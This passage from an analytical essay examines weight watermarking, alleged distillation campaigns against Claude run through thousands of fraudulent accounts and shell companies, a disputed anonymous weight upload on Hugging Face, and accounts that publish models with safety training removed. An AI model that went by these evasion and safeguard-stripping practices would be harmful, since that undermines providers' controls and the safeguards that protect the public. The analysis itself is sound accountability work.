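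The method works less well when several licensees pool their copies. Liu and colleagues report that they could identify at least one member of a group of 100, but that test had only 100 licensees, all of them guilty, so any accusation would have been correct. With 10,000 licensees and the standard code, the method worked reliably only for groups of up to five. The owner makes no accusation when the evidence is ambiguous, which protects innocent licensees but lets some guilty ones escape.

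Watermarking also makes models slightly less accurate. The marked copies kept about 97% of the original models' accuracy on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Once a company has offered the same file to everyone, a watermark can't link a copy to a particular recipient.

### From the copy to the person

Even a perfect watermark would have identified only Mistral's customer. Finding the employee required records outside the weights, such as access logs or messages, showing who at that company had handled the file. The download link left in the LLaMA torrent had the same limitation. Chemists faced a similar problem in Syria, where impurities in sarin could show whose recipe it was but not who had ordered the attack.

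A watermark that traces a leak to a customer company, but not to an employee, gives the company more reason to fear disgrace than the leaker. Suppose that the watermark always identifies the right customer, and that 30 employees there could have copied the file. If the company kept no records and suspicion falls on all of them equally, the leaker has about a 3% chance of taking the blame. With a stigma of 100 and a gain of 10, the expected penalty is about 3, which is too small to outweigh the gain. The company, though, is certain to be identified. It therefore has a strong reason to control and record access to the file, and those records could restrain its employees.

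A watermark can also incriminate the innocent, because if a thief publishes a stolen copy, the mark identifies the licensee it was stolen from. Liu and colleagues list theft as a way an adversary might obtain a model, but they still describe the watermark as a way to find the responsible licensee. In the condition for restraint, a licensee with poor security has a high q, because it may well be blamed for a leak it did not commit. An owner who finds a match should therefore investigate before blaming the licensee.

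### Models trained on another model's answers

None of these methods settles a newer kind of dispute, in which a company copies a model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts and trains another model to imitate its answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when the strong model belongs to a competitor that forbids it.

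A model trained to imitate another model's answers starts from its own random weights, so its units have no reason to line up with those of the original. Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent by definition. A negative ancestry test therefore clears a company of copying the weights but leaves open whether it trained its model on the original's answers.

Planted answers would probably not carry over either, unless the imitator happened to send one of the secret prompts. A statistical watermark in the text is more likely to carry over. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models learned such a watermark from another model's writing, but the watermark did not hold up well under further training.

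Resemblance is also weak evidence. A Reddit user quoted in AINews' *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of "industrial-scale distillation attacks"* (2026) said that the GLM models, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, may identify themselves as Anthropic's model Claude. This suggests that they were trained on Claude's outputs, but they could have learned this from the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online, so an accuser needs evidence of who sent Claude the prompts.

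### How Anthropic named the companies

Anthropic used such evidence in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid such distillation.

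Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. Several DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in step, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. The data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

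Anthropic named the companies but not the researchers and staff. It described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders had to take much of the case on trust. It also had an interest in being believed, because it competed with the companies and supported American restrictions on chip exports to China, which it said the findings justified.

Other American companies made similar complaints, which makes the accusation more credible, although they had similar interests. Just Security reports that three leading American developers disclosed such activity that February, and that OpenAI told a congressional committee DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions.

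In a June letter to American senators, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, Anthropic named three more companies and said that the original three had continued.

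| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Later allegations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | No total; it set up a shell company that resold access to American models |
| Alibaba | Not accused | More than 151 million from May to July |
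| Zhipu | Not accused | More than 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | More than 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No total; it bought records of other people's exchanges |

### The replies

None of the first three companies had responded publicly or to journalists when TechInformed reported on the February accusation. Assad's government had at least disputed the evidence against it. Silence made sense if the companies thought their customers did not care, since a denial would have kept the story in the news.

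Other people defended them, mostly by disputing whether the act was wrong. According to AINews, in a large share of the replies on X, people accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because AI companies had trained their own models on text from the internet without asking its authors. A popular Reddit post was titled "Distillation when you do it. Training when we do it." Others thought that copying on this scale was different because it could reproduce a model's most valuable skills without its safeguards. Fortune (2026) presented the affair as a dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

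After Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, the Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who attributed the charges to "technological hegemony anxiety". Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that he considered distillation a common technique and thought Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Anthropic also accused SenseTime three months later.

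The charge of hypocrisy addresses only part of the accusation. A critic who thinks all AI companies copy without permission could still object to the fake accounts, and Anthropic's September report says the services behind them also used stolen credit cards. But most of the public argument was about copying, and Anthropic's own record on copying was open to attack. The same conduct might have drawn more stigma if the accuser had a cleaner record.

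### Whether the accused stopped or suffered

If Anthropic's figures are right, being named did not restrain DeepSeek or Moonshot, which both continued the activity on a large scale. DeepSeek's alleged total for two weeks in July is about 80 times the total in the February accusation. The figures do not prove that the companies did more after the accusation, because they cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting the activity. Anthropic gave no later figure for MiniMax.

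MiniMax allegedly hid its link to the shell company, which might suggest shame. But it also had a practical motive, since Anthropic would have banned any account it knew to be MiniMax's. Anthropic relied more on barriers than on stigma. It banned accounts, required suspicious users to prove their identity and changed Claude so that its answers were less useful for training.

There is no clear sign that the accused companies lost users or standing. All three original companies ranked among the 15 best on a widely used leaderboard when the accusation appeared, but the leaderboard measures the quality of models, not the companies' reputations. Moonshot still had many customers afterwards. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as its own model's work.

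That allegation could do Moonshot more harm than the original one. Its customers had little reason to mind if it copied from an American competitor. But some had entered confidential material, including passwords for company systems, and according to Anthropic they could not have known that the material was going to another company.

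## The 2026 "numbat" upload and anonymous accounts on Hugging Face

In autumn 2026, an anonymous account called burner22 offered the public what it said were the weights of an unreleased Anthropic model, on a Hugging Face page called *numbat*. This leak may never have happened, whereas LLaMA and Mistral's model had leaked, so people could immediately ask who was responsible for those leaks.

### What burner22 posted

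The uploader described the files as a checkpoint, a copy that developers save before a model has finished training. It supposedly came from the next model in Anthropic's powerful Mythos class and had about 14 trillion parameters, in 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes. The uploader also listed code for running the model, some test results and roughly the last 400 steps of a training log. The uploader invited others to copy the files ("Mirrors welcome") but did not welcome questions about their source, and answered only "Yes" when asked "Is this real?"

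At the start of November the page showed 5,846 downloads in the past month and 68 likes. Few people can have downloaded the whole model, since 5,846 full copies would total about 45,000 terabytes. A download also doesn't mean that someone believed the claim, as *vacuum-16t*, a joke upload that openly contains nothing, had 827 downloads in a month.

### Whether the files are genuine

burner22's first argument was the codename. According to the uploader, a comment in the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reads "Remove this section when we launch numbat." Anthropic had accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of that code in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, though no model weights. But even if the comment is there, anyone who read the code could have borrowed the name.

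The uploader also argued that the design fit expectations for Anthropic's next model, but those expectations are guesses about a secret design. The remaining arguments were that the numbers in the files decode correctly and that the file sizes add up. A program that filled the files with invented numbers could pass the same checks.

Hugging Face listed the model at 6.8 trillion parameters, less than half the claimed size. The difference could come from how the parameters were counted. burner22 said most of the weights took up four bits each, so two would fit in a byte, and a counter that treated every byte as one parameter would report about 7 trillion. The total file size is also plausible, because 14 trillion half-byte weights need 7 terabytes, and their scaling factors could account for most of the rest.

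The listing is also no evidence that the files contain a working model. According to *leviathan-19t*, another joke upload, Hugging Face calculates the size from the headers, the labels at the start of each file, and never reads the numbers that follow. The maker of leviathan-19t declared 19 trillion parameters and set them all to zero. Uploading the 16.5 trillion zeros of vacuum-16t required sending less than a megabyte, because the system sends identical blocks of data only once. A forger who used random numbers to make numbat more convincing would have had to upload all 7.72 terabytes, but that would take only about 17 hours on a fast home connection of one gigabit per second.

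The uploader, burner22, gave an odd explanation for the format of the weights. They are in NVFP4, which Nvidia designed for its own chips, but burner22 said Anthropic's staff had used it to test the model on fewer of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Software can convert between formats, so the story is not impossible.

Nobody outside Anthropic has an official copy of an unreleased model to compare with the upload. In earlier cases, outsiders could check the LLaMA torrent against Meta's official files, and Mistral confirmed that miqu was its own. An ancestry test could reveal that a forger had reused a public model, but it could not show that the files came from Anthropic. Running the model would expose a crude fake, but burner22 estimated that holding the weights alone would take about 85 Trainium2 chips, far more than a hobbyist has.

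Neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face appears to have commented publicly on the upload, and no published analysis seems to have settled whether it was real. A hoax seems more likely, because everything burner22 offered as proof was easy to invent. Someone with a working model could have offered stronger proof, such as its solution to a problem that no public model could solve.

### How false leaks weaken the penalty for real ones

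Many AI hoaxes are harmless because their makers show readers that they are joking. In June 2026 people circulated specifications for an imaginary Mistral model with 30 trillion parameters. Qiaeru's *Le Chaton Fat the model too fat to be true* (2026) notes that the specifications copied the vocabulary of real launches but included a speed of "1,000 meows per second". burner22 gave no such sign. The claim was also easier to believe because Anthropic had suffered real lapses. The source code leak happened in March, and Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group of users had gained unauthorised access to the company's Mythos model.

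People noticed the numbat announcement but could not tell whether a violation had actually occurred. If people believe a false announcement, they blame a company that lost nothing. In the condition for restraint, this raises q, the chance that the innocent take the blame, and it can make good security less worthwhile.

Suppose that a company would save 10 by neglecting its security, and that a reputation for losing models would cost it 100. Neglect raises the chance of a real leak from 5% to 30% a year, which adds an expected loss of 25, so the company has good reason to be careful. Now suppose that in seven years out of ten, a convincing hoax disgraces the company however careful it is. Being careful then helps only in the other three years, so the added expected loss falls to 7.5, which is less than the company would save. The hoaxes raise the chance that a careful company is blamed (q)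 from 5% to about 72%, but raise the chance that a careless one is blamed only from 30% to 79%.

After enough hoaxes, people may stop believing any announcement, which protects the guilty. Suppose some evidence is four times as likely to accompany a real leak as a hoax. If half of all announced leaks are real, that evidence makes a new one 80% likely to be real. If only one in ten is real, the same evidence makes it only 31% likely. A company that had lost its weights could then dismiss the leak as a hoax. A company that had lost nothing would issue the same denial, so outsiders could learn little from the denial alone.

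A copyright complaint from Anthropic would be stronger evidence that the leak was real. Hugging Face prohibits knowingly misleading information in such complaints, so Anthropic could honestly claim the files only if they were its own. Hugging Face also publishes the takedown notices it receives, so a company might hesitate to demand the removal of a real leak because the demand would help to authenticate it. The page was still up at the start of November, which is slight evidence of a hoax, but Anthropic may have held back to avoid authenticating a real leak.

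### What Hugging Face knows and can do

The public does not know who burner22 is, but Hugging Face may have some idea. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require new users to supply an accurate email address, username and full name. *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, a page on the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, shows that these terms were still current in October 2026. The terms do not mention checking identity documents, so a made-up name and a disposable email address would probably be enough to register. The company asks for payment details only from users who buy a paid service.

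Hugging Face also records the date and location of each session, the internet address and the type of device, whether or not the user is honest, under a privacy policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Automatic Collection of Session, IP, and Device Data*. The company may share such data with government authorities, according to ConductAtlas' *Government and Legal Disclosure*. An uploader can hide from this kind of tracking with the right software, as Joshua Schulte did, but one careless login could identify them. Even then, Hugging Face might stay silent, as Meta did about the LLaMA leaker, and it would have another reason to do so because its users expect privacy.

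Hugging Face can remove a model much more easily than it can identify whoever uploaded it. Its terms forbid misleading content and let it take down anything it finds concerning. It could remove numbat without deciding whether the files were real, because real files would infringe Anthropic's rights and fake ones would mislead the public. It can also close the account without notice.

In practice, the company relies heavily on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion about it. Staff may then ask the uploader to cooperate, remove the model or suspend the account. An uploader can contest a copyright complaint, after which the claimant has 14 business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. American law requires the uploader to give a name and address when contesting, so burner22 could not properly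 contest a copyright complaint and stay anonymous.

Politicians and regulators have criticised how little Hugging Face checks in advance. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) describes tests by the research group AI Forensics, in which seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes even though the testers did not try to get around safeguards. In a letter to Clément Delangue that July, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited AI Forensics' review of nearly 500 applications on the site, which found that only 3% showed signs of checking what they produced and none checked what users put in. A platform that misses much of this material is unlikely to investigate every anonymous model.

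Hugging Face could limit what new accounts may upload. It already has storage quotas, which count a file's declared size even if the file contains only zeros, and the maker of vacuum-16t gave this as the reason for stopping at 16.5 trillion parameters. But the quotas still allow very large uploads. In August 2026, Solenopsisbot's *NullNet Mini* declared 1.2 quadrillion parameters, which would take up about 600 terabytes. Hugging Face could require proof of identity before a new account publishes several terabytes. Most hobbyists would never notice, because the models they share are hundreds of times smaller. The rule would stop a casual hoaxer, but someone with a stolen model could use a torrent instead, as llamanon did.

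Removal also does nothing about copies elsewhere. When somebody closes an account, Hugging Face aims to delete their files within 90 days, but it leaves copies made by other users. Other sites have the same problem. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai decided to remove models that imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised to save the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

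### Throwaway accounts and lasting pseudonyms

The name burner22 suggests an account that its owner meant to abandon. If somebody proves that numbat is fake, the owner can open another account the same day. Unlike Shawn Presser, burner22 had no reputation to lose. This is a weak reason to doubt the upload, because a real leaker would also want an account with no history for investigators to search. The Shadow Brokers also started with no reputation, and they overcame the problem by giving away samples that experts could check.

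Other anonymous accounts keep one name for years and build a following. Many of them publish altered versions of open models. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can change them, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with this safety training removed.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of them published only one. Output rose from about 89 originals a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. The figures are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements.

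*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier count of 11,598 models without effective safeguards. The researchers checked 84 of these at random, and none had effective safeguards. Users had downloaded 25 of the models more than a million times each. But the most popular, with over 19 million downloads, was an ordinary Mistral model originally released without safeguards, so these figures exaggerate the demand for altered models. A third of the models had also spread to other platforms.

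Repackaging is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the copies that 10a Labs counted, and one of them, mradermacher, made 2,905. It has been active since at least January 2024 and takes requests from the public, which have led to about 3,000 discussions. If such an account posted broken or fraudulent files, people would take their requests elsewhere, and if Hugging Face closed it, it would lose both its audience and its files.

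The threat of losing that audience makes an account reliable but not cautious about what it shares, because its followers want the altered models. Like the library-going criminal in Goffman's example, a publisher of altered models has most to fear from their own circle, here the users who find that a model still refuses their requests.

Most people apparently use these accounts' models without praising or condemning them. Lin and colleagues found that the models averaged 15,461 downloads but only seven likes. Approval sometimes includes payment. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model from the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of such models. Other accounts then repackaged that version 73 times. None of these publishers seems to have faced public censure like the statement against Kilcher after GPT-4chan, although some of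 their models are far more capable than his.

Researchers condemn the trade in general. Lin and colleagues describe it as a growing threat that needs countermeasures, and 10a Labs classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications it found using such models as explicitly malicious. But 10a Labs did not try to identify who was behind the accounts. Many of the other applications could serve legitimate purposes, such as computer security research. This helps explain why a publisher can keep a good reputation among users who would never help a criminal.

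Closing a lasting account hurts its owner more than closing a throwaway one, but it may do little to limit the supply of models. The second-largest repackager, Triangle104, had made 936 copies when 10a Labs collected its data. Triangle104's profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, for reasons that are not public, but other accounts still offer versions of the models.
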